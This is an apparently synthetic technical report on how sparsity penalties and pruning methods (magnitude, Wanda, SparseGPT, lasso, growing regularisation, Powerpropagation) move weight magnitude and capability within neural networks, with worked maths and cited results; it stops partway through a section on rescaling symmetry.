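# How sparsity penalties affect where weight magnitude and capability sit in pruned neural networks

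## Weights, pruning and sparsity penalties

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Most weights are stored in matrices, and a layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and passes on the result. Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually to make it smaller or reduce the computation needed to run it. A sparsity penalty is a term in the training loss that pushes chosen weights towards zero. Engineers often apply one before pruning so that the weights they delete are already small. The penalty might move what the network has learned out of the penalised weights and into the others, or it might only make the penalised weights smaller.

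### Where a transformer keeps its weights

Much recent work on pruning concerns large language models, which take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the transformer's components and give their equations in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

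An embedding matrix holds one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the row for each token of the text. That row is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total with one vector per token position. Each layer adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from a feed-forward block:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(\text{norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

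After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each earlier position counts, the value matrix determines what information the block takes from each position, and the output matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

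The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the form now common it has three matrices, gate, up and down:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here Swish is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shazeer proposed this layer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) as a replacement for an older two-matrix layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Each entry of the wide intermediate vector is a neuron. A neuron corresponds to one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix, so deleting it means deleting all three.

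The "norm" in the equations above is usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so the two norms in each layer have 8,192 gains in total, compared with about 218 million weights in the layer's seven matrices.

Those matrices differ greatly in size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a recent open model with 52 layers, a stream 6,656 wide and 19,968 neurons per layer. Each feed-forward matrix has about 133 million weights, and the three in each layer together make up 20.7 of the 25.2 billion weights in the stack, or 82 per cent. The embedding and unembedding matrices add 1.34 billion each. Jokar's *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports feed-forward shares for a range of released models, from 60.0 per cent (Qwen3-0.6B) to 91.4 per cent (the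 first gemma-2b). A penalty on the feed-forward matrices therefore covers most of a typical model, while one on the attention matrices covers a fairly small part of it.

All these parts communicate through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer subtracts it. Because blocks share this channel, if a penalty weakens one block's contribution, another block can in principle learn to add something similar.

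### Pruning and how to measure its effects

Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in a matrix, while structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, neurons, heads or layers. The semi-structured 2:4 pattern falls between the two. It sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, which some graphics processors can exploit for speed. Structured pruning leaves smaller ordinary matrices that run fast on any hardware, but it reduces quality more. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note that pruning methods can easily remove 90 per cent of the individual weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, but that removing more than half of the network in whole columns without losing accuracy is hard even with extensive retraining.

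Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) distinguish two senses of sparsity in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*: the property of having some weights at exactly zero, and the share of weights that are zero. This report uses the second sense. Published figures for language models need care because usually only the matrices inside the layers are pruned. "50% sparsity" then means that half the weights in those matrices are zero and the embeddings are untouched.

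Most pruning methods for language models need calibration data, a small sample of text that they run through the model to see what inputs each matrix receives. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, and many later papers did the same. In *D2Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues compared the inputs reaching a middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B on C4 with those on the downstream tests and found that their size differed markedly, so a score computed on one text may not accurately reflect what a weight does on another.

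Recovery training is further training after pruning to regain lost performance. For example, in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) had the pruned model generate continuations and trained it to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. A score taken after this step reflects the extra training as well as the pruning. A skill that has come back may have been in the surviving weights all along, or the model may have relearned it during recovery training.

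Two measures recur in nearly every paper. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on a text,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big),$$

and lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right when its prompt contains no worked examples and it has had no training on that particular test.

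Perplexity and task accuracy can disagree about the effect of pruning. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned Meta's OPT-175B to the 2:4 pattern, its perplexity on Wikipedia text worsened slightly, from 8.35 to 8.74, but its accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 75.6 to 80.9 per cent. They treat perplexity as the more stable measure and accuracy on single tasks as noisy. Salim and colleagues, however, distrust perplexity. In their structured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30 per cent sparsity, and language modelling was the last ability to decline. Both concerns seem fair. Perplexity measures general damage well but gives little indication of which abilities have declined.

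### Three scores for choosing weights

Magnitude pruning, the oldest common rule, scores each weight by its absolute value, $|w|$, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. It needs no data and uses size as a proxy for importance.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a second score under the name Wanda. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that reaches it:

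$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. The reason for the second factor is that a few inputs inside large language models are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a small weight on one of these can matter a good deal. Wanda also ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share. Sun and colleagues found that this grouping helped in language models, even with plain magnitude as the score, but not in image classifiers.

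SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, goes further and changes the weights that remain. For each matrix it looks for a set of weights to delete, and new values for the survivors, that keep the matrix's output on the calibration data as close as possible to the original. Its score for a weight is

$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top},$$

which is the squared output error that remains after the other weights have made the best available adjustment. (This is a second-order importance score, a family with a longer history.)

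Pruning one weight from a set of three is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the inputs have norms 10, 1 and 2 over the calibration data. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_3$ rise and fall almost together (their cosine similarity is 0.98), and $x_2$ is orthogonal to both.

| Weight | Magnitude score | Input norm | Wanda score | Output error after adjusting the others |
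|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | **0.2** | 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| $w_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | **0.5** | 0.50 |
| $w_3$ | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | **0.36** |

Magnitude pruning removes $w_1$, while Wanda removes $w_2$. Wanda's choice is correct if the other weights stay fixed. Its score for a single deletion equals the norm of the change in the output, so removing $w_1$ would do four times as much damage as removing $w_2$. If the other weights can be adjusted, removing $w_3$ does the least damage, even though it is the largest of the three. This is because $x_1$ carries nearly the same signal as $x_3$, so raising $w_1$ from 0.2 to about 0.38 makes up for most of the loss.

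The last column shows the exact calculation. To make this practical for matrices with millions of entries, SparseGPT goes through the columns in a fixed order and adjusts only weights in columns it has not yet reached. This repair is therefore possible only if $w_3$ comes before $w_1$.

Magnitude pruning harms real models much more than Wanda or SparseGPT does, though the size of the gap varies. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B without recovery training. Mean zero-shot accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0 per cent to 46.9 with magnitude pruning, 54.2 with Wanda and 54.9 with SparseGPT. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares magnitude pruning and Wanda on newer models, also at 50 per cent sparsity. On LLaMA-3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.14 to 310.68 with magnitude pruning and to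 9.86 with Wanda. The damage from magnitude pruning was much smaller on LLaMA-2 13B, where perplexity rose from 4.57 to 6.37, compared with 5.46 for Wanda.

Yu and colleagues point out that a very large input inflates Wanda's score for every weight attached to it, including weights that contribute little. Wanda also does not adjust the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, which appears to hurt its performance at high sparsity. At 70 per cent sparsity on LLaMA-3-8B, Xiong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 114.3 for Wanda and 38.9 for SparseGPT.

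### Sparsity penalties and two separate questions

All three scores take a trained network as given and pick weights from it. A sparsity penalty acts earlier, while the weights are still changing: it adds to the task loss a cost that grows with the size of the penalised weights,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_P \rVert .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\theta_P$ for the penalised ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much task performance is traded for smaller weights. The norm determines whether weights only shrink or reach exactly zero, and whether they do so individually or in groups. The unpenalised parameters appear only in the first term, so they can grow or change in whatever way lowers the task loss.

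After a model is trained with a sparsity penalty, anyone with its weights can find where the large ones are by summing absolute values by matrix or layer, without running the model. Finding which parameters the model needs for a capability, such as doing arithmetic or following instructions, takes experiments. Ferrando and colleagues treat the localisation of behaviour as a separate subject with its own methods. The most direct of these is ablation, which sets a component to zero or replaces its output and measures how much performance drops. A drop in performance still needs interpreting. Salim and colleagues suspect that much of the drop they saw on knowledge and mathematics tests came from models that could no longer answer in the expected form, rather than from lost knowledge.

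Knowing where weight magnitude is concentrated does not establish where capability sits, and the gains in the norm layers are the plainest reason. If a gain is 10 and the weights that multiply that coordinate are around 0.2, changing the gain to 1 and multiplying those weights by 10 leaves the network computing exactly the same function, as Jokar proves for the general case. Wanda's scores do not change either, since the inputs shrink by the same factor. The reverse can happen during training. If the penalty covers the matrices but not the gains, the matrices can shrink and the gains can grow without changing the computation.

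The three-weight example gives another reason. Removing its largest weight did the least damage, because a second input carried almost the same signal. How much a weight matters depends on its input and on how well the other weights can compensate for its removal, and neither can be determined from the weight's size.

A sparsity penalty might halve the norm of the feed-forward matrices while the attention matrices grow. The attention weights may now perform a function that the feed-forward weights performed before, which is called transfer. Alternatively, the feed-forward weights may still perform it with smaller values, or the model may have become worse at the task. Norms alone cannot distinguish these cases. Zeroing the feed-forward weights in both the penalised model and the original, then testing each on the task, distinguishes them much better. If the skill survives only in the penalised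 model, that model's remaining parameters have become sufficient for it.

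## How a penalty on some weights changes the others

If the task loss is quadratic (it rises with the square of the distance from its minimum), there are exact formulas for how a sparsity penalty changes both the penalized and the unpenalized weights. A real network's loss is more complicated, but a quadratic usually approximates it well near a minimum.

### Which penalties give exact zeros

If training without a penalty would leave a weight at $w_0$, and moving it to $w$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{h}{2}(w-w_0)^2$, then $h$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. The same change in the weight raises the loss more when $h$ is larger.

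An L2 penalty (weight decay, or ridge) adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. At the new minimum the slope of the total, $h(w-w_0)+\lambda w$, is zero, so

$$w = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,w_0 .$$

The weight shrinks by a fixed proportion. It never reaches zero, because the push from the penalty is $\lambda w$, which weakens as the weight gets smaller.

An L1 penalty (the lasso) adds $\lambda|w|$, and its push towards zero is $\lambda$ whatever the size of the weight. For a positive $w_0$, the slope is zero at $w = w_0 - \lambda/h$, provided that this is positive. Otherwise the task loss pulls the weight away from zero with a force of at most $hw_0$, which is no more than $\lambda$, and the weight stays at exactly zero. The formula for both signs is the soft threshold:

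$$w = \text{sign}(w_0)\,\max\!\big(|w_0| - \lambda/h,\; 0\big).$$

The group lasso adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2$, where $w$ is now the vector of all the weights in a group. The gradient of this norm is a vector of length 1 pointing along $w$, so the push on the group as a whole has constant strength, just as the L1 push on a single weight does. If the curvature is $h$ in every direction, the group keeps its direction and loses $\lambda/h$ of its length:

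$$w = \max\!\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h\lVert w_0\rVert_2},\; 0\Big)\,w_0 .$$

All the weights in a group reach zero together because the penalty uses the group's norm without squaring it. The squared norm is the sum of the squared weights, so penalizing it is an ordinary L2 penalty, which does not set weights to exactly zero.

With $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalties act on weights of 0.3 and 1.2 as follows:

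| Penalty | Weight starting at 0.3 | Weight starting at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Group lasso, both weights in one group | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The group lasso keeps the small weight because it shares a group with a large one. If the second weight had started at 0.4 or less, both would be zero.

Ordinary gradient descent with an L1 penalty doesn't produce these exact zeros. Each step moves a small weight by a fixed amount, so the weight keeps crossing zero instead of settling there. To get exact zeros, engineers apply the soft threshold after each step or, when training ends, remove all weights whose magnitude is below a cut-off.

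L1 also takes $\lambda/h$ off every weight that survives, including the most useful ones. Seto, Wells and Zhang (2020), in *HALO*, review penalties that avoid this bias by giving each weight its own coefficient. The adaptive lasso, for example, sets the coefficient to the inverse of the weight's size in an earlier run, so weights that were large before now feel little push. Seto and colleagues point out that magnitude pruning amounts to a version of this with two runs. Their own penalty makes the coefficients trainable:

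$$\xi\sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\lambda_j^2} + \psi\sum_j |\lambda_j| .$$

If each $\lambda_j$ takes its best value for the current weight, the penalty on a weight grows only as the cube root of its size. The penalty therefore pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight grows, and it barely affects large weights.

### One penalised weight and one free weight

Now suppose the output depends on two inputs of equal size through weights $a$ and $b$, whose best values are both 1. The penalty covers only $a$:

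$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12\big[(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + 2r(a-1)(b-1)\big] + \lambda|a| .$$

Here $r$ is the overlap between the two inputs, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The product term links the weights. When $r$ is positive and $a$ falls below 1, raising $b$ above 1 makes this term negative and recovers some of the loss.

Setting the slope with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = 1 + r(1-a)$, so $b$ gains $r$ for every unit that $a$ loses. The slope with respect to $a$ is $(a-1) + r(b-1) + \lambda$ while $a$ is positive. Substituting for $b$ turns this into $(a-1)(1-r^2) + \lambda$, and setting it to zero gives

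$$a = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{1-r^2}, \qquad b = 1 + \frac{r\lambda}{1-r^2} .$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.18$, $a$ falls to 0.5 and $b$ rises to 1.4. At $\lambda = 0.36$, $a$ reaches zero and $b$ reaches 1.8, and increasing $\lambda$ further changes neither weight.

If $r = 0$, $b$ stays at 1, and shrinking $a$ only makes the model worse. If $r = 1$, the task depends only on the sum $a+b$, so even the smallest penalty sends $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 2 without increasing the task loss. $b$ can therefore replace only the part of $a$'s contribution that its own input also carries. The table gives the task loss after removing $a$ completely, first with $b$ left at 1 and then with $b$ at its new best value.

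| Overlap $r$ | Best $b$ once $a$ is zero | Loss if $b$ stays at 1 | Loss once $b$ adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column is $(1-r^2)/2$. SparseGPT's score for deleting $a$ is twice this, $1-r^2$, so training with a strong enough penalty gradually reaches the compensated solution that SparseGPT calculates directly.

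The free weight can compensate by shrinking. With $r = -0.8$, the inputs tend to cancel each other, and removing $a$ lowers the best $b$ from 1 to 0.2. The loss after adjustment is again 0.18. An increase in the unpenalised weights is therefore not a reliable sign of transfer, even in a model with two parameters.

When both weights are penalised and $r = 1$, an L1 penalty is the same however the total is divided between $a$ and $b$, so which one stays nonzero is arbitrary. An L2 penalty is smallest when they share the total equally. This fits the account in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (Qasim and Javed, 2026) that L1 can become unstable when inputs are strongly correlated, while L2 shrinks weights stably but does not select among them. Penalising only one weight removes the ambiguity about which weight is kept, because the function moves to the unpenalised one.

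At $r = 0.8$, the loss is 0.5 after deleting $a$ outright and 0.18 after penalising it to zero first. The losses differ because $b$ adjusts while the penalty shrinks $a$, but has not yet adjusted immediately after the deletion. If training continues after the deletion, $b$ moves to 1.8 and the loss also falls to 0.18. With $a$ fixed at zero, the loss is a parabola in $b$ with a single minimum, which gradient descent with a suitable step size finds from any starting point. In this model, penalising $a$ to zero before pruning therefore gives the same final result as deleting it and then continuing to train.

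### Penalising only the weights due for removal

Choi, El-Khamy and Lee (2018), in *Learning Sparse Low-Precision Neural Networks With Learnable Regularization*, used this division into penalised and free weights to prune compact image classifiers designed for phones. Their partial L2 penalty covers only the weights that magnitude pruning would remove:

$$P = \frac1N \sum_{|w|<\theta} w^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the total number of weights and $\theta$ is the pruning threshold. To remove half the weights, for instance, they set $\theta$ to the median magnitude. They recompute it at every training step, so a weight can escape the penalty if the task loss pushes it above the threshold, and another weight then takes its place.

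They also learn the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty $P$ during training, by adding $\lambda P - \log\lambda$ to the task loss. For a given $P$, the best $\lambda$ is $1/P$, so $\lambda$ tends to rise as the penalised weights shrink. This counteracts the weakness of an ordinary L2 penalty, which pushes less on weights as they get smaller. By the end of training, the penalised weights are tightly clustered around zero, and deleting them does little harm.

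On ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, MobileNet's accuracy fell from 70.9 per cent to 70.2 with half its weights removed, and to 69.5 with 60 per cent removed. ShuffleNet's fell from 65.4 per cent to 65.3 and 63.6 at the same two levels. These losses are small for networks that were already compact. Choi and colleagues say that the free weights adjust to minimise the damage, but they report no control in which they delete the same weights first and then train the rest for equally long. Capability may have moved to the free weights during the penalty phase, or the removed weights may have mattered little in the first place. DReSS and TRSP, two later methods for language models, also penalise the parts they are about to remove.

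### When the order matters in deep networks

Unlike the two-weight model, deep networks have a non-convex loss with many minima, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Deleting many weights at once can leave the network at a poor starting point for retraining. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If deletion removes the weights that kept its input positive, the neuron may output zero on all the training data. Its own weights then receive no gradient, so retraining them cannot make it active again. A slowly rising penalty lets the rest of the network adjust while the neuron still works.

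Short training can also make the order matter, even in the convex model. After $a$ is suddenly deleted, the other weight has to move from 1 to 1.8. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches only 1.52 after ten steps, and the loss is 0.22 instead of 0.18. Someone who stopped there would conclude that penalising first works better, especially if they did not count the training steps under the penalty.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Pruning via Growing Regularization*, tested the order directly on image classifiers. They ranked each layer's filters (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) by the sum of their absolute weights and marked the smallest for removal. In one arm they deleted the marked filters at once. In the other, which they call GReg-1, they applied an L2 penalty to the marked filters, raised it in small steps from 0 to 1, and only then deleted them. By that point the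 marked filters were typically less than a thousandth the size of the others. Both arms removed the same filters and had the same fine-tuning afterwards. Accuracy for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was as follows:

| Filters removed per pruned layer | Deleted at once | Penalised, then deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.97 | 93.06 |
| 70% | 91.88 | 92.23 |
| 90% | 87.34 | 89.49 |
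| 95% | 82.79 | 85.97 |

The unpruned network scored 93.36. The penalty's advantage is negligible at 50 per cent and grows to about three points at 95 per cent. It does not depend on how the filters were chosen, since the penalty also raised mean accuracy from 86.85 to 89.08 when Wang and colleagues marked 90 per cent of the filters at random in five separate runs. They attribute the gain to the model transferring its expressive power to the remaining weights. Their evidence is the final accuracy, as they did not test what the surviving filters did before and after.

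The two arms also differed in how long they trained. At the default settings, the penalty rises over 100,000 training steps, or roughly 500 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 120 passes of fine-tuning. The length of this phase seems to matter little, because raising the penalty ten times faster gave almost the same accuracy at 90 per cent (89.40). But that version still trained for about 50 more passes than the arm without a penalty.

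Three years later, much of the same team found that fine-tuning could explain a good deal of such differences. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) returned to the simple method of deleting the smallest filters of ResNet-50 all at once. The method originally used 20 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning at a low learning rate. They gave it the 90-epoch schedule that growing regularisation had used on ImageNet. With computation reduced by a factor of 2.31, it reached 75.24 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.16 for GReg-1 and 75.36 for a second variant, GReg-2. At a factor of 2.56, the scores were 74.77, 74.85 and 74.93 respectively.

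The same study shows how incomplete training can be mistaken for a real difference. The team removed 95 per cent of the filters in selected layers of ResNet-34 and fine-tuned for 90 epochs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 79.57 per cent with a starting learning rate of 0.1 and 77.64 per cent with 0.01. With 60 more epochs the lower rate reached 79.59 per cent, so the gap had come from stopping too early. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), by the same team, had proposed that pruning is best understood as a way to initialise a network for fine-tuning, and that the weights inherited from the full network are a poor initialisation. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* (2021) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that repeated hard pruning with a well-planned retraining schedule can beat many methods that prepare a network for pruning, given the same total number of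 training steps.

The ImageNet comparison covers only moderate pruning, where the CIFAR-10 differences were also small. At 90 per cent sparsity and above, a gradual penalty may have a real advantage, or sudden deletion may just need longer retraining. The evidence does show that a penalty can leave a network in better condition when weights are deleted. This matters most when little or no retraining is feasible, as is often the case for large language models.

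### Using a rising penalty to reveal curvature

GReg-2, the other method in Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper, uses the penalty to choose which filters to remove. By the L2 formula at the start of this section, a weight for which the loss has high curvature keeps more of its size than one with low curvature under an equal penalty. Raising the penalty on all weights should therefore separate high-curvature weights from low-curvature ones.

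For a whole network, the curvature is a matrix $H$, the Hessian, whose off-diagonal entries describe how weights interact. If the weights start at a minimum $w^*$ and the penalty rises by $\delta$, the new minimum is

$$\hat w = (H + \delta I)^{-1} H w^* .$$

If $H$ is diagonal, the weights do not interact, and weight $i$ keeps a fraction $h_{ii}/(h_{ii}+\delta)$ of its size. Computing $H$ for a deep network is impractical, but this method does not require it, because training under the higher penalty moves the weights by amounts that depend on the curvature.

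Interactions make the argument less secure. For two weights the exact solution is

$$\hat w_1 = \frac{(h_{11}h_{22} - h_{12}^2 + \delta h_{11})\,w_1^* + \delta h_{12}\,w_2^*}{(h_{11}+\delta)(h_{22}+\delta) - h_{12}^2},$$

and the same with the indices exchanged for $\hat w_2$. Wang and colleagues drop the term $\delta h_{12}w_2^*$ because $\delta$ is small, and conclude that the weight with higher curvature still keeps more of its size. But the term $\delta h_{11}w_1^*$, which they keep and on which the conclusion rests, is also proportional to $\delta$. With $h_{11}=2$, $h_{22}=h_{12}=1$, starting weights of 2 and 1, and $\delta = 0.1$, the first weight keeps 95.4 per cent of its size and the second 99.2 per cent, although the first has twice the curvature. The term they drop is also the one through which one weight compensates for another. The derivation is sound when weights interact weakly,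 or when interacting weights have similar sizes, but not in general.

The algorithm first raises the L2 penalty on all filters together until the penalty reaches 0.01, and then ranks the filters by size. After that, it raises the penalty only on the smallest filters, as GReg-1 does, and gives the others a slightly negative penalty so that they can regain their former size. In several networks and datasets, the spread of filter sizes widened steadily as the penalty rose.

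GReg-2's better ranking added little accuracy, though. With ResNet-50's computation on ImageNet reduced by a factor of about three, GReg-2 scored 73.90 per cent and GReg-1 73.75, compared with 76.13 for the full network. With 82.7 per cent of individual weights removed instead of whole filters, GReg-1 scored 75.45 and GReg-2 75.27, both slightly above the 75.20 of WoodFisher, which approximates the Hessian explicitly. GReg-1 ranks by initial size alone, so these results give only weak support to the idea that separating weights by curvature finds better ones to remove.

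### Concentrating magnitude in a few weights

Another way to prepare a network for pruning is to make its large weights larger while its small ones shrink or stay small. Magnitude pruning then has a clearer boundary to work with. Schwarz, Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Powerpropagation*, do this without any penalty, by changing how the network stores its weights. Training adjusts a parameter $v$, and the network uses

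$$w = v\,|v|^{\alpha-1}, \qquad \alpha > 1 .$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for $v$ is the usual gradient for $w$ multiplied by $\alpha|v|^{\alpha-1}$, so small parameters get small updates. The effect on $w$ is stronger because the change in $v$ is multiplied by the same factor again to give the change in $w$. With $\alpha = 2$, a small step of plain gradient descent changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $|w|$, so a weight of 0.01 changes a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient.

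A weight at exactly zero never moves, and weights rarely change sign. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam would largely cancel the effect, since they rescale updates to compensate for small gradients. Schwarz and colleagues therefore apply the optimiser to the gradient for $w$, then multiply the result by the extra factor. They also checked that initial size alone does not decide which weights survive. The overlap between the largest weights before and after training rose with $\alpha$, but small weights could still grow enough to escape pruning.

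They first removed weights by magnitude without any retraining. At some levels of sparsity, accuracy improved by up to 33 per cent on CIFAR-10 and up to 18 per cent on ImageNet. They then combined the method with iterative pruning, which removes weights in stages during training and lets the network recover in between. The gains for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were much smaller, with accuracy rising from 73.7 to 74.4 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity and from 70.6 to 72.1 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity. This fits the findings on retraining, since adjusting the network after weights are removed can also recover much of the accuracy that preparing it beforehand preserves.

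Yun, Jo and Lee (2025), in *Weight Concentration Regularization for Improving Pruning Robustness Under High Sparsity*, add an explicit penalty that rewards unequal weights. For each layer $\ell$ they take the variance of the absolute weights and penalise its reciprocal:

$$\psi(w) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{\text{Var}(|w^{(\ell)}|) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty pushes weights above the layer's average magnitude up and those below it down. It therefore differs from L1 and L2, which push every weight towards zero. A layer with $n$ weights satisfies

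$$\text{Var}(|w|) = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2\,(n - H)}{n^2}, \qquad H = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_1^2}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2},$$

where $H$ is now the Hoyer measure of sparsity, not the Hessian. It equals 1 when a single weight is non-zero and $n$ when all weights have the same magnitude. For example, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same sum of squares. The variance of their magnitudes is 0 in the first case, which makes the penalty enormous, and 0.75 in the second, which makes it about 1.3.

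Yun and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without this penalty and removed the smallest weights in a single step, with no retraining. They repeated the comparison with several optimisers, including SAM, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Optimiser | Penalty | Unpruned | 92% removed | 96% removed |
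|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | 92.75 | 31.60 | 19.69 |
| SGD | yes | 92.63 | 80.24 | 25.70 |
| SAM | no | 95.19 | 87.20 | 48.36 |
| SAM | yes | 94.08 | 93.91 | 92.08 |

In the last row, which combines SAM with the penalty, the largest 8 per cent of the convolutional weights are enough for almost all of that network's accuracy, with no further adjustment. Magnitude and capability are therefore concentrated in the same small set of weights. Accuracy before pruning is about one point lower. With SGD, the benefit nearly disappears at 96 per cent sparsity, so the penalty alone does not produce this result.

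The results for language models are more modest. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on commonsense questions using LoRA, which leaves the original matrices fixed and trains a small low-rank update to each. They then removed the 30 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitude from the adapted matrices. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the penalty raised average accuracy after pruning from 66.5 to 69.5 per cent. For Llama-3.2-1B, it raised accuracy after pruning from 43.1 to 47.6 per cent but lowered accuracy before pruning from 67.4 to 64.6. With an L1 penalty instead, the Llama model's accuracy was 61.1 per cent before pruning and 24.6 after.

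The published code penalises only trainable matrices. Under LoRA, these are the small update matrices, but pruning removes weights from the much larger matrices they modify. The penalty could therefore affect the pruned weights only indirectly, which may be one reason the gains were smaller.

Scaling up all the weights in a layer also reduces this penalty, without concentrating magnitude in a few of them. Doubling every weight quadruples the variance and cuts the penalty to about a quarter, while the relative sizes of the weights stay the same. In a ResNet, the normalisation after each convolution divides out the scale of the convolution's output, so doubling its weights barely changes what the network computes.

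## How magnitude can move while the function stays the same

In the two-weight model, the contributions of the weights add up, so the free weight can replace only the information that its own input carries. Many weights in a network multiply each other instead. A penalty on one factor can shrink it without increasing the task loss, because the other factor can grow to compensate.

### One neuron with one penalised weight

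Consider a neuron with a single input $x$, an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $v$:

$$f(x) = v\,\text{ReLU}(wx), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing $w$ by $c$ and multiplying $v$ by $c$ therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input, which is an example of a rescaling symmetry. Suppose $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, and an L1 penalty covers only $w$:

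| $w$ | $v$ | Output for positive $x$ | Penalty | Output after deleting $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | $6x$ | $2\lambda$ | 0 |
| 0.2 | 30 | $6x$ | $0.2\lambda$ | 0 |
| 0.002 | 3,000 | $6x$ | $0.002\lambda$ | 0 |

Shrinking the penalised weight while enlarging the free one can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function. The norms change as they would under transfer, but the neuron depends on $w$ as much as before.

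Magnitude pruning can delete the more important neuron after such a change. Suppose the network also has a second neuron with both weights equal to 1, so the total output is $7x$. At first, pruning the smaller incoming weight deletes the second neuron and removes $x$ from the output. Once the first neuron has $w = 0.2$, the same rule deletes that neuron instead and removes $6x$.

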